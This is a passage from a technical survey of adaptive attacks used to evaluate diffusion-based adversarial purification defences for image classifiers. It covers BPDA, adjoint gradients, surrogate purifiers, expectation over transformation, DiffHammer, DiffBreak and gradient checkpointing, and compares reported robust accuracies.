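If the identity function is unsuitable, the attacker can choose a stand-in that follows the defence more closely. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each colour value into a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every threshold the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The identity can't replace this encoding because the output has a different shape from the input. Each entry also jumps from 0 to 1, so the encoding has no usable gradient.

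Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump on the backward pass with a ramp that starts at the threshold and rises with the colour value. The defence's designers had built their own attack for the encoded values, and the model kept 50% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10. BPDA with the ramp reduced accuracy to 1% at half the perturbation limit and to 0% at the full limit. When the designers added adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

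For a more complicated defence, the attacker can train a small network to imitate it and differentiate that network instead. The network is trained once, and each gradient then takes a forward pass through the real defence and a backward pass through the network. However, a network trained to match the defence's outputs may not match its derivatives. For example, the averaging filter barely changes smooth images, so a network trained on them could score well by returning its input unchanged, even though its derivatives would differ from the filter's.

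A closer approximation of a defence doesn't always give a better attack. ME-Net randomly discards pixels and then reconstructs the image by a method that has no convenient derivative. Its designers had attacked it by replacing both steps with the identity when computing gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found that the reconstruction looked almost the same as the image with missing pixels, so they differentiated the discarding step exactly and kept the identity only for the reconstruction. This attack was slightly worse than using the identity for both steps, which had reduced accuracy to 15% once they averaged over 40 random masks. They couldn't get the classifier below 10% even without this preprocessing, so there was little left to gain.

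Tramèr and colleagues give their most general warning about BPDA when discussing a different defence, which tries to detect adversarial images. The defence rejects an image if an attack needs too many gradient steps to change the classifier's answer. Its designers tested it with an attack that had four loss terms, using BPDA for the two they could not differentiate. Tramèr and colleagues abandoned that loss. They made an adversarial image that the classifier misclassified with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both of the detector's checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without a single detection.

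They concluded that BPDA isn't a general-purpose way to optimise through arbitrary functions, and that a loss "must already be *almost differentiable*" for it to work. Rounding meets this condition because a straight line approximates it closely, but a count of attack steps doesn't because no simple function approximates how it changes with the input.

### The adjoint method

The adjoint method aims for the exact gradient in little memory. It treats denoising as a continuous process, $dx/ds = h(x, s)$, where $s$ is time along the path from the noisy image to the clean one and $h$ contains the denoising network. Let $a(s)$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the image at time $s$. It obeys its own equation:

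$$\frac{da}{ds} = -\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} a$$

The attacker runs the defence forward and keeps only the final image. At that end of the path, $a$ is the classifier's gradient. A numerical solver then works back to the start, recomputing the image and updating $a$ at each step. The attack only has to store one evaluation of the network in memory at a time, however long the path is. If the purifier is random, the solver has to reuse the noise from the forward run.

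The method depends on how accurately the solver retraces the path. Suppose $dx/ds = -x$ and the solver takes steps of 0.1. Each forward step multiplies the value by 0.9 and each backward step by 1.1, so one of each leaves 99% of the original value, and ten of each leave about 90%. In a purifier, such errors would make the solver evaluate the network's derivative at slightly wrong images. A denoiser also brings different noisy images closer together, so running it backwards can push them apart and magnify the errors.

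In 2022, Nie and colleagues evaluated DiffPure with the adjoint method. The method's gradient was exact in theory, but nobody had compared it with ordinary backpropagation through the same purifier.

### The surrogate process

A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps. To go from noise level $t$ directly to a much lower level $s$, it first estimates the clean image and then puts back the noise that belongs at level $s$:

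$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_s - \sigma^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \sigma z$$

Here $\sigma$ controls how much of that noise is freshly drawn. With $\sigma = 0$, the step adds no new noise, and the method is called DDIM. A standard larger value gives DDPM, the random version.

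In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim based an attack on this shortcut. They ran a purifier with fewer steps, backpropagated through all of them, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. They used 20 steps instead of 100 for DiffPure, and 24 instead of 144 for GDMP.

Unlike BPDA, this attack uses the stand-in, a shorter purifier, for both the forward and backward passes. This can work because the short purifier adds and removes the same amount of noise as the long one, so the classifier receives a similar image. The attack fails if the two purifiers respond differently to a change in their input.

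Lee and Kim estimate that an experiment with 200 attack steps, averaging 20 random runs at each step and running the network 30 times per gradient, would still take almost ten days on one A100 GPU.

### What changed when the gradients improved

Before 2023, most designers of purification defences treated BPDA as the strongest adaptive white-box attack. Lee and Kim tested this on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. For the diffusion-based defences, they used 512 test images and averaged every gradient over 20 random runs. The table shows the robust accuracy under attacks using each kind of gradient.

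| Defence | BPDA | Adjoint | Surrogate | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 74.38% | 46.84% | |
| DiffPure without randomness in denoising, 10 steps | | 70.47% | 36.41% | 35.96% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | | 24.06% | |
| ADP | 66.91% | | | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | | | 0% |
| SODEF | | 57.76% | | 49.28% |

ADP is an earlier purifier that takes at most eight steps, few enough to differentiate in full. DISCO predicts a clean colour for each pixel from the area around it. SODEF, which isn't a purifier, adds a layer whose internal process pulls similar inputs towards the same stable point.

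DiffPure without randomness in denoising gives the most informative test of the adjoint method, because Lee and Kim could also compute the full gradient. Attacks using the adjoint method left accuracy about 35 percentage points higher than attacks using full backpropagation. A surrogate with just four steps came within half a point of full backpropagation. The adjoint gradient that they computed was therefore badly wrong for the attacker's purposes, although the theory behind it is exact.

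Such an error can reverse the conclusion about a defence, as it did with SODEF. The classifier had 53.69% accuracy under attack without SODEF. Adding SODEF raised this by four points when the attack used gradients from the adjoint method, but lowered it by more than four when the attack used the full gradient.

The comparison with BPDA was less even because BPDA ran for 100 steps and PGD for 200, so the gaps may not come entirely from the gradients. Still, another 100 steps would be very unlikely to close gaps of 33 to 52 points. BPDA also ranked the defences wrongly, putting GDMP about nine points above ADP when the stronger attacks put it about nine points below.

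Another example comes from testing GDMP with and without guidance, which pulls the cleaned image back towards the input to preserve its content. Under BPDA, accuracy was about 75% without guidance and between 74% and 76% with either of two kinds, so guidance seemed harmless. Under the surrogate attack, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with one kind and 6.88% with the other. Guidance was letting the attacker's changes back in, which the BPDA results did not show.

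Lee and Kim recommended differentiating the whole defence where memory allows and using a surrogate rather than the adjoint method where it doesn't. They also recommended PGD over AutoAttack for these defences. The practical case for surrogates was strong in 2023, but Lee and Kim had no full gradient for DiffPure to compare with. The 46.84% figure was therefore only an upper bound on DiffPure's robust accuracy, though a much tighter one than 74.38%.

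### How many denoising steps the attacker needs

A coarser surrogate weakened the attack on DiffPure. Robust accuracy was 46.84% with 20 surrogate steps, 50.12% with ten and 62.93% with four. Even the four-step attack lowered robust accuracy by over 11 points more than the adjoint method did, with a fraction of the network runs.

Lee and Kim then varied the attacker's steps from one to 20, the most that 40 GB of memory allowed, while the defence used its maximum number of steps. More steps helped the attacker slightly against a purifier with 100 levels of added noise, but sometimes made the attack worse when there were 200 levels.

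They don't isolate the cause, but they note that a surrogate reduces the randomness of a long denoising process. Each step of the random version adds fresh noise and another Jacobian to the product, so gradients from different runs may differ more as the number of steps grows. A longer surrogate can therefore be closer to the defence on average but give a worse estimate from a limited number of runs.

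For example, suppose one entry of the true gradient is 1. A short surrogate gives 0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs, and a long one gives 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, averaging 20 runs gives the right sign about 94% of the time with the short surrogate and 81% with the long one. With several hundred runs, both would almost always give the right sign.

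Repeated purification showed a similar effect. When the defence cleaned the image three times, the most effective attack modelled two rounds, and against five rounds the best attack modelled three. Lee and Kim also proposed their own defence, with eight rounds and 470 denoising steps in total. They tried six surrogates on it, which left accuracy between 55.82% and 62.73%, compared with 88.40% under BPDA. The strongest surrogate used only three rounds and seven denoising steps. They reported the lowest accuracy, as an evaluator should, because the theory gives no way to identify that surrogate in advance.

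The surrogate doesn't need to use the same type of denoising as the defence either. When Lee and Kim attacked a DDPM purifier using gradients from a DDIM purifier, or the reverse, robust accuracy was only about two to three percentage points higher than with matching gradients.

Wang and colleagues used a DDIM purifier as a surrogate to attack other kinds of purifier, including filters and JPEG compression. The attack used the same classifier as the target but had no access to the target's purifier. With perturbations limited to 4/255, it succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. But images made with a weak purifier transferred poorly to stronger diffusion purifiers. A surrogate seems to need to be at least as strong as its target, which would also explain why the classifier alone is a poor one.

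### Approximate gradients in recent evaluations

Researchers still use BPDA and surrogates to support new defences, but high accuracy under BPDA is weak evidence of robustness, as the results for GDMP and DISCO show. Similarly, an energy-based purifier's accuracy fell from 54.90% under BPDA to 6.08% when Du and colleagues used full gradients.

In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested their purifier, which keeps the broad, low-frequency structure of the input and uses a diffusion model to restore the fine detail. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.07% under BPDA and 59.39% under PGD with a surrogate.

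Their BPDA comparison also includes two other purifiers, with accuracies of 88.43% and 88.40% under attack. All three are almost as accurate under this attack as on clean images, and they differ by less than the variation between runs, so the test can't show which is the most robust. The surrogate result is stronger evidence, but Pei and colleagues acknowledge that defences are hard to evaluate because computing gradients accurately and quickly remains difficult.

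*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA as the adaptive attack on a system that detects synthetic speech. The system decides whether to purify each recording before passing it to the detector. The attack runs this whole process in the forward pass and uses the identity in the backward pass, because backpropagating through the purifier takes too much computing. It uses 20 steps and eight random runs per step on 240 recordings. Including the decision in the forward pass is good practice, but the purifier is a diffusion model, and on images the identity has done worst with this kind of purifier.

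The evidence for another recent purifier, *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026), is harder to interpret. The purifier uses 232 optimisation steps to search near the input for an image that a generative model can reconstruct well after noise has corrupted it. Hoang and colleagues fix the random numbers, so the same input always gives the same output, and they assume that the attacker knows those numbers. This removes noisy gradients and makes the test stricter in that respect than many others.

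They tested the defence with attacks transferred from the bare classifier and with BPDA using the identity. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 attack steps and a limit of 8/255, for the smallest and largest distances they let the purifier move an image.

| Largest move by the purifier ($\ell_2$) | Clean images | Transfer | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

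Transfer barely lowers accuracy, while BPDA at the smaller distance lowers it by 43 points. The increase from 48.17% to 69.08% may be because a purifier that can move an image further removes attacks better, or because the identity approximates that purifier less well. An $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of at most 1.74 on CIFAR-10, so the purifier can move the image further than the attacker can. If it works as intended, it also maps many nearby inputs to almost the same output, so its Jacobian is close to zero in many directions and far from the identity.

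Hoang and colleagues also ran BPDA for 200 steps on 1,000 images, and accuracy was 67.9%. This could mean that the attack had found nearly all the adversarial examples it could, or that the identity approximation gave the same wrong gradient signs at every step.

They used BPDA because clipping and repeated optimisation make their purifier hard to differentiate. Clipping is a minor obstacle, since its slope is 1 inside the allowed range and 0 outside it. The 232 optimisation steps are a serious one, because each step already uses gradients of a large network, which the attacker would have to differentiate again. This difficulty explains the approximation but doesn't make the 69.08% a tighter bound.

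Their comparison with other defences may also be uneven, because the older defences probably faced a stronger attack than the new one did. They list ADBM at 47.7% and DiffPure at 42.2% under BPDA with random runs, taking both figures from the ADBM paper. But *AMRM-Pure* (2026) names Li and colleagues, who proposed ADBM, among the researchers who have computed complete gradients through diffusion purifiers. The DiffPure figure is also far below the 81.45% that Lee and Kim measured with BPDA.

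Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, argue that an attack on this kind of purifier may be testing an easier substitute for the defence if it leaves out the optimisation loop or fails to track the gradients inside it. They found that such mistakes can severely inflate measured robustness.

Their own purifier shows how easily this can happen. At each step it computes a cleaner target image $T(x)$ and moves the current image towards it. To save time, the purifier treats the target as fixed while it computes the move. With plain gradient descent and step size $\eta$, the step and its true Jacobian are

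$$x' = (1 - 2\eta)\,x + 2\eta\,T(x), \qquad J = (1 - 2\eta)\,I + 2\eta\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}$$

If the attacker's software also treats the target as fixed, the last term disappears, leaving the identity matrix times a constant. For small $\eta$, PGD then takes the same sign step as it would with BPDA. An evaluator could believe that the attack differentiates the whole defence when it is using the identity. Wesego and Rooshenas tested their purifier both with BPDA and with attacks that keep the gradients through the loop.

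Some designers now avoid the problem by making the purifier short enough to differentiate. *NADD* (2026) describes the surrogate process as the most precise way to approximate the gradient, but its own purifier has only 38 denoising steps, so its main tests use full gradients. It uses BPDA only to compare with older results. *AMRM-Pure* also uses full gradients in its main tests.

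## How do attacks handle defences that use randomness?

An attacker who differentiates through every step of a randomised purifier still gets the gradient for only one random run. The defence draws new noise when it classifies the attacked image, so a change that fools one run may fail on the next. The attacker therefore needs an image that fools the defence under new noise.

### Averaging over random runs

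With expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all the runs the defence could make, rather than the loss in any one of them. As Athalye and colleagues point out, the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(g(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(f(g_i(x)), y)$$

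Here $g_i$ is the cleaning stage with its $i$-th set of random draws, and $N$ is the number of runs. The attacker makes new draws at every attack step.

Some defences average the classifier's outputs over many runs before classifying an input. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) notes that an attack that averages losses doesn't quite match such a defence, because the attacker should average the outputs first and then compute the loss. Du and colleagues average the outputs first.

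The EOT estimate is unbiased, but it can be very noisy when $N$ is small. Its typical error falls only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. In the earlier example of a gradient entry with a true value of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 between runs, a single run gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 10 runs raises this to 74%, 64 runs to 95% and 128 runs to 99%.

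Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, measured this noise on a CIFAR-10 image protected by DiffPure. For each $N$, they computed 20 EOT gradients and recorded each one's distance from the gradient least like it. The distance dropped steeply at first and levelled off at around 64 runs. This fits the formula, since the error at 64 runs is an eighth of the error at one run, and doubling the number of runs again removes little more in absolute terms. They consider 10 runs a workable default and recommend at least 64 when accuracy matters most.

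### What the runs cost

The *ADBM* paper attacked DiffPure with 200 PGD steps and 20 runs per step. This took 4,000 backward passes per image, as many as AutoAttack's default for randomised defences. To shorten each pass, the paper used five denoising steps in the purifier instead of 100. Cutting these to one hardly changed DiffPure's robust accuracy, which was 42.2% with five steps and 43.0% with one.

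Other evaluators save on attack steps. *NADD* also averages 20 runs, but takes 200 attack steps on CIFAR-10 and only 20 on ImageNet.

Momentum reduces the noise with less computation than adding runs at each step. The attacker keeps a running average of past gradients, so runs from earlier steps still contribute. If each step keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new gradient, the noise falls as much as it would with 19 times as many runs per step. The gain is smaller in practice because the true gradient changes direction as the image changes. The strongest attack in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* combines momentum with sign steps, which made the attack much stronger than steps along the raw gradient did.

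Randomness can also disrupt an attack's choice of step size. AutoAttack adjusts its steps according to how the loss is progressing, which is hard to judge when the loss is noisy. With full gradients and 20 runs per step, *ADBM* measured 62.70% robust accuracy for DiffPure under AutoAttack but 42.2% under plain PGD. Du and colleagues found almost no such gap, as their version of DiffPure kept 42.75% accuracy against AutoAttack's variant of PGD and 41.76% against PGD with a fixed step. Noise therefore doesn't always defeat an adaptive step size, but it makes AutoAttack risky as the only test.

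An attack that averages gradients over 20 runs per step can give fairly repeatable results. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times and classified each result by averaging 50 purifications. Accuracy was 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3%, so the highest and lowest results differed by two images. But an attack can also fail repeatably if its average gradient is accurate but doesn't lead to images that the model misclassifies.

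### When runs pull in different directions

EOT works best when most runs share a weakness, so that one perturbation fools them all. If different runs have different weaknesses, their gradients conflict, and a perturbation based on the average gradient may fool none of them. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue in *DiffHammer* (2024) that this happens with diffusion purifiers.

Suppose an attacker can move one colour value up or down by at most eight levels. In 60% of runs (group A) the attack works best with the value raised by eight levels, and in the other 40% (group B) with the value lowered by eight. Let $r$ be the change and let the losses be

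$$L_A = 4 - \frac{(r-8)^2}{8}, \qquad L_B = 4 - \frac{(r+8)^2}{8}$$

A loss of zero means that the attack fools half the runs in the group, and the logistic function converts other losses into probabilities. The average loss peaks at $r = 1.6$, where the attack fools about 15% of all runs. Raising the value by the full eight levels would fool 59% of runs, nearly all of them from group A.

Conflicting runs don't weaken the attack if one compromise works against both groups. If the two peaks are instead at $+2$ and $-2$, the average loss is highest at $r = 0.4$, which fools 97% of runs.

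Theorem 1 in *DiffHammer* gives a condition under which averaging fails. Each group's loss must have a single peak and curve downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. If the peaks are far enough apart, given their heights and how sharply the losses curve, the highest average loss is no greater than the larger of the two groups' peak losses, each weighted by the group's share of runs. In the example, the peaks must be at least about 14 levels apart, and they are 16 apart.

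The averaged gradient in this example is the exact gradient of the average loss, which is the wrong goal because a very low loss in group B can outweigh success in group A. An attacker who maximised the share of runs fooled would choose eight levels.

The theorem shows that the problem can occur, but not how often, because real losses are not simple parabolas. Wang and colleagues also built a toy dataset with four clusters of points, in which diagonally opposite clusters belong to the same class. For points near the diagonals, the noise determines which cluster the purifier moves the point towards, and the gradient is horizontal in some runs and vertical in others. They suggest that real classes may behave similarly. For example, a perturbation that makes a cat look like one breed of dog may not help in a run where the purifier moves the image towards another breed.

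Wang and colleagues' evidence from real images is less direct. When they attacked DiffPure and ran it ten times on each CIFAR-10 image, 46.3% of the images fooled some runs but not all. Conflicting weaknesses would produce this result, but so would a single shared weakness that the attack had only partly exploited, with the noise deciding which runs failed. They also used the gradients to sort the runs into two groups and found that gradients differed significantly between the groups, but sorting them this way would be expected to produce some difference. They acknowledge that the causes of the conflict are not fully understood.

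### Attacking the runs that share a weakness

*DiffHammer* looks for the largest group of runs that one perturbation could fool, and concentrates on that group. Each attack step works as follows:

1. The attacker cleans the current image ten times with fresh noise and classifies each result.
2. For each run, the attacker backpropagates through the classifier only. This gives a cheap gradient at the purified image, the same one that BPDA with the identity would use.
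3. The attacker looks for one change to the purified images that would fool as many runs as possible. The current losses and cheap gradients are enough to predict the effect, so this takes no further runs of the networks.
4. Each run gets a weight between 0 and 1, which is its predicted chance of being fooled by that change. The attacker multiplies the cheap gradients by these weights and adds them up.
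5. The attacker chooses a representative run, the one whose own sign step would fool the most runs according to the same kind of prediction.
6. The attacker sends the weighted sum backward through the purifier, using the noise and intermediate images of the representative run alone.
7. The attacker mixes the result with the gradients from earlier steps and gives it to an ordinary attack, such as PGD or AutoAttack, which updates the image.

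The method uses expectation maximisation, a standard statistical procedure, to alternate between estimating which runs belong to the group and improving the perturbation for that group. If all the runs share a weakness, they get equal weight and the attack optimises the same average as EOT.

This example shows how the weights work with three runs, where each purified image consists of two numbers that can each change by at most 1. The loss is the highest wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, so a positive loss means the attack has succeeded. The loss starts at $-2$ in every run. The approximate gradient is $(2, 1)$ in two runs and $(-5, 1)$ in the other.

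The plain sum is $(-1, 3)$, so a sign step lowers the first number and raises the second. This fools the odd run out by raising its loss to 4, but lowers the loss of each matching run to $-3$. Raising both numbers would bring the loss of each matching run up to $+1$ and fool them both. *DiffHammer* again uses the logistic function, which gives each matching run a weight of 0.73 and the other run 0.002. The weighted sum is about $(2.9, 1.5)$, so the sign step raises both numbers and fools two runs instead of one.

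### Sending one gradient through one run

Gradient grafting is the shortcut in step 6. Let $u_i$ be the cheap gradient from run $i$, $q_i$ its weight and $J_i$ the Jacobian of the purifier in that run. The exact weighted gradient needs a backward pass for every run. Grafting replaces all the Jacobians with $\hat J$, the one from the representative run:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\, J_i^{\top} u_i \;\approx\; \hat J^{\top} \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\, u_i$$

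The two sides are equal if every run has the same Jacobian, and close if the Jacobians are similar. BPDA approximates more crudely, replacing every $J_i$ with the identity matrix.

This assumption fits poorly with the argument for selecting runs, because if runs conflict when the purifier rebuilds the image differently each time, their Jacobians probably differ too. Selection should help, since runs that share a weakness may also have similar Jacobians, but the method selects runs using the gradients that take little compute and never checks whether the Jacobians are similar. Because it uses a single Jacobian, averaging over runs doesn't reduce the noise in the Jacobian itself. Only changing the representative from step to step, together with the mixing in step 7, can reduce that noise.

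Wang and colleagues tested how much each part of the gradient contributes by measuring average robustness, the share of correct classifications across all images and ten random runs of each. Against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the complete attack reduced average robustness to 42.54%. With only the weighted approximate gradients and no backward pass through the purifier, it was 69.98%, nearly the same as the 70.74% they measured with BPDA. On DiffPure, then, the weighting barely helped unless it was combined with a real Jacobian.

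This fits the finding in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that diffusion purifiers make substantial, structured changes even to clean images.

Using full gradients for all ten runs instead of the grafted gradient lowered DiffPure's average robustness by only 3.52 points and took about ten times as long. On GDMP, another purifier, average robustness was 30.02 points higher with approximate gradients alone than with grafting, and 3.09 points lower with full gradients. On LM, a purifier that adjusts the image in five optimisation steps to make it more probable under a diffusion model, the differences were 41.29 and 0.63 points. Computing one real Jacobian therefore recovered most of the attack strength lost by using approximate gradients alone.

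Increasing the number of runs from 10 to 20 lowered DiffPure's average robustness by a further 1.41 points, and reducing it to five raised robustness by 1.44 points. The number of runs mattered much less than whether the attack had a backward pass through the purifier.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues compared the attack with BPDA and PGD, both using EOT, on 512 images. Each attack had up to 150 steps. Each cell in the table gives average robustness first, then worst-of-ten robustness, which counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly in all ten runs.

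| Defence | No attack | BPDA | PGD | *DiffHammer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.98% / 76.56% | 70.74% / 36.72% | 52.73% / 31.05% | 42.54% / 22.66% |
| GDMP | 93.26% / 83.79% | 80.57% / 51.95% | 49.41% / 36.91% | 41.64% / 27.54% |
| LM | 87.77% / 74.61% | 55.27% / 27.54% | 17.99% / 9.38% | 16.15% / 8.01% |

On DiffPure, *DiffHammer* lowered average robustness by about ten points more than PGD and 28 more than BPDA. It reached 90% of the best attack's effect within 20 steps, while PGD did not reach that level in 150. Its lead over PGD was smaller under other perturbation limits, at about three points for 4/255 and four for an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5.

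Some of that lead may not come from selecting runs. The comparison included attacks designed to transfer between models, which change the input at random or smooth the gradient but treat all runs alike. One that smooths the gradient reduced DiffPure's average robustness to 45.04%, and one that varies the input reduced GDMP's to 43.40%. Both were within three points of *DiffHammer* and well ahead of PGD. Two transfer attacks that try to reduce the variance of the gradient were less effective against DiffPure, leaving its robustness at 50.55% and 59.12%. Wang and colleagues take these weaker results as support for their argument, because an attack that generalises across all runs has to work on the conflicting runs too.

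*DiffHammer* lost its advantage over PGD when DiffPure was followed by an adversarially trained classifier. With one such classifier, average robustness was 53.30% under PGD and 53.65% under *DiffHammer*. Wang and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, which makes the classifier's gradients smaller, so they vary less between runs.

### The reply from *DiffBreak*

Kassis and colleagues found errors in how the *DiffHammer* code computed gradients through the purifier. They corrected these and reran the attack on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with the same limit, ten runs per step and up to 100 steps. They compared it with a plain attack, AutoAttack using an ordinary average of full gradients. They scored each attack by worst-of-ten robustness and by majority vote, in which the defence gives the most common answer from ten runs.

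| Attack with corrected gradients | DiffPure, worst-of-ten | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, worst-of-ten | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| *DiffHammer* | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

Under majority vote, selecting runs lowered accuracy on DiffPure by 1.17 points more than plain averaging did, a difference of three images out of 256. On GDMP it was the weaker attack, leaving accuracy more than eight points higher than plain averaging did. Kassis and colleagues conclude that *DiffHammer* has no advantage over the standard attack and can be counterproductive.

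Correcting the gradients made a bigger difference than selecting runs. In *DiffHammer*'s own results, PGD left worst-of-ten robustness at 31.05% for DiffPure and 36.91% for GDMP, and the new attack lowered these figures by eight or nine points. (*DiffBreak* appears to swap the two PGD figures.) The plain attack with corrected gradients was 14 points below the old PGD figure on DiffPure and 30 points below it on GDMP. The images and the update rule differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 30-point gap. PGD's weakness in the original comparison seems to have come largely from bad gradients rather than averaging.

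Kassis and colleagues dismiss the worst-of-ten differences as random variation, which seems too quick for DiffPure, where *DiffHammer* left 26 images robust and the plain attack left 44. If the two results were independent, that gap would be about 2.3 standard errors, close to the gap of about 2.4 in the plain attack's favour on GDMP under majority vote, which they treat as real. Concentrating on some of the runs may help when a single success is enough and matter less when the attack must succeed on most runs. But worst-of-ten robustness on GDMP shows no such benefit, so it would take a larger test to settle this.

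They also object on theoretical grounds. They prove that, given enough runs, the averaged gradient is the correct gradient for the expected outcome over the purifier's entire random process. They argue that runs don't stay in fixed vulnerable and invulnerable groups, because an attack that follows this gradient changes how the purifier behaves. This counts against Theorem 1, which assumes a fixed split, but it is weaker against the attack itself, because the attack draws new runs and new weights at every step. Following the correct gradient also doesn't guarantee that the attack will end with a good result, as the example with two groups showed.

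Conflicting gradients remain a possible problem, but there is little evidence that they explain why earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers failed. Ordinary averaging may also be less vulnerable to conflict than the theorem suggests. With cross-entropy loss, a run in which the classifier is very confident of the right answer has a small gradient at the purified image, so the runs closest to misclassification already tend to contribute more to the average.

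### What grafting still saves

The re-run tested *DiffHammer* as a whole, so the poor result on GDMP could come from the weighting, from grafting or from both. An attacker can use grafting alone by giving every run the same weight. The value of grafting then depends on how much time the extra backward passes take.

Grafting saves less than tenfold when measured in network runs. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, ten full gradients through a 100-step purifier take as long as 3,000 forward passes run one after another. Grafting takes as long as 1,200, because it still needs all ten forward runs but only one backward run. The larger saving that Wang and colleagues measured probably depends on how the GPU schedules the work. Forward runs need little memory, so a GPU can process many of them together, while ordinary backward passes may have to run one at a time.

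Kassis and colleagues removed much of that difference with gradient checkpointing, which keeps memory use low enough to process many backward passes together too. On an A100 GPU with 40 GB, one attack step on a CIFAR-10 image took about 17 seconds with either one run or ten, and only 53 seconds with 128. At ten runs per step, grafting would save almost no time on that system.

The potential time savings are greater for larger images. For an ImageNet image, a step took about 16 seconds with one run and 75 with eight. Purifying the image without computing a gradient took about 7 seconds with one run and 25 with eight. A grafted step with eight runs would take those 25 seconds plus roughly 9 for the single backward pass, a little under half the time needed for the exact average.

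## Is the exact gradient affordable, and does it beat the approximations?

Gradient checkpointing makes it practical to compute the exact gradient through a long purifier, because it needs GPU memory for only one denoising step at a time and takes at most about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, purifiers typically have lower robust accuracy under exact-gradient attacks than under attacks that use BPDA or the adjoint method, often by 20 to 40 percentage points. Exact-gradient attacks have a smaller advantage over attacks that use a correctly built surrogate process, between zero and about nine points.

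### How gradient checkpointing works

Ordinary backpropagation keeps the inner values of every denoising step in memory, but each step passes only an image to the next. An attacker who saves those images can recompute everything else when it is needed:

1. Run the purifier forward with recording switched off. At each step, save the image $x_t$ that enters the step and the noise $z_t$ that the step adds.
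2. Classify the purified image $x_0$ and backpropagate through the classifier alone. This gives $a_0 = \nabla_{x_0} L$.
3. Load $x_1$ and $z_1$, switch recording on, and run the last denoising step again.
4. Backpropagate through that step to get $a_1 = J_1^{\top} a_0$, then delete the record.
5. Do the same for $x_2$, $x_3$ and so on up to $x_K$, using $a_t = J_t^{\top} a_{t-1}$.
6. Multiply $a_K$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_K}$, the constant from the noising stage.

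Checkpointing gives the same product of Jacobians as ordinary backpropagation. It also avoids the solver errors of the adjoint method, because the attacker loads the saved images.

### What it costs

For a purifier with 100 denoising steps, ordinary backpropagation takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes of the denoising network. Checkpointing adds 100 forward passes. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, the total time rises by a third, from the equivalent of 300 forward passes to 400. Du and colleagues found that checkpointing doubled the time on their energy-based purifier, perhaps partly because their code copies data between the GPU and main memory. With checkpointing, GPU memory use stayed constant up to 1,500 steps, while ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150.

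The saved images and noise still take up space outside the GPU. A CIFAR-10 image needs about 2.4 MB per run with 100 steps and 37 MB with 1,500. Twenty runs of 150 steps on a 256-by-256 image need nearly 5 GB. Kassis and colleagues roughly halve this by saving a random seed and regenerating the noise from it. GPU memory use still grows with the number of runs processed together. On a 40 GB A100, Kassis and colleagues could fit at most 128 runs for a CIFAR-10 image and eight for an ImageNet image.

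Time is now the main constraint. On the same hardware, Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per CIFAR-10 image with exact gradients, 23 with the adjoint method and about four with a surrogate. A complete experiment on 510 images took nine days for the diffusion purifier on GPUs with 12 GB of memory. *ADBM* puts its attack on DiffPure at 400,000 runs of the denoising network per image. The recomputation doubles this to 800,000 forward runs.

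Shortening the purifier from 100 steps to five saves much of this time, because an exact gradient then needs a twentieth of the network runs. This need not weaken the defence. In *ADBM*'s tests with the DDIM version of the denoising process, DiffPure had 41.21% robust accuracy with 100 steps and 42.16% with five, and its accuracy on clean images was only about one point lower with five.

### DiffAttack and its extra loss

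*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) described the first use of checkpointing to attack diffusion purifiers. Its version, called segment-wise forwarding-backwarding, saves the intermediate images and rebuilds one segment of the calculation at a time. On an RTX A6000 GPU with batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, memory use was almost constant up to 1,000 steps, while the ordinary method could not reach 30 steps.

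They thought that memory was only part of the problem. The classifier's loss enters at the very end of a calculation with thousands of layers, so its gradient might vanish or explode before it reached the input. They therefore added a loss at intermediate steps:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[\omega_t\, d(x_t^{\text{noised}}, x_t^{\text{denoised}})\big]$$

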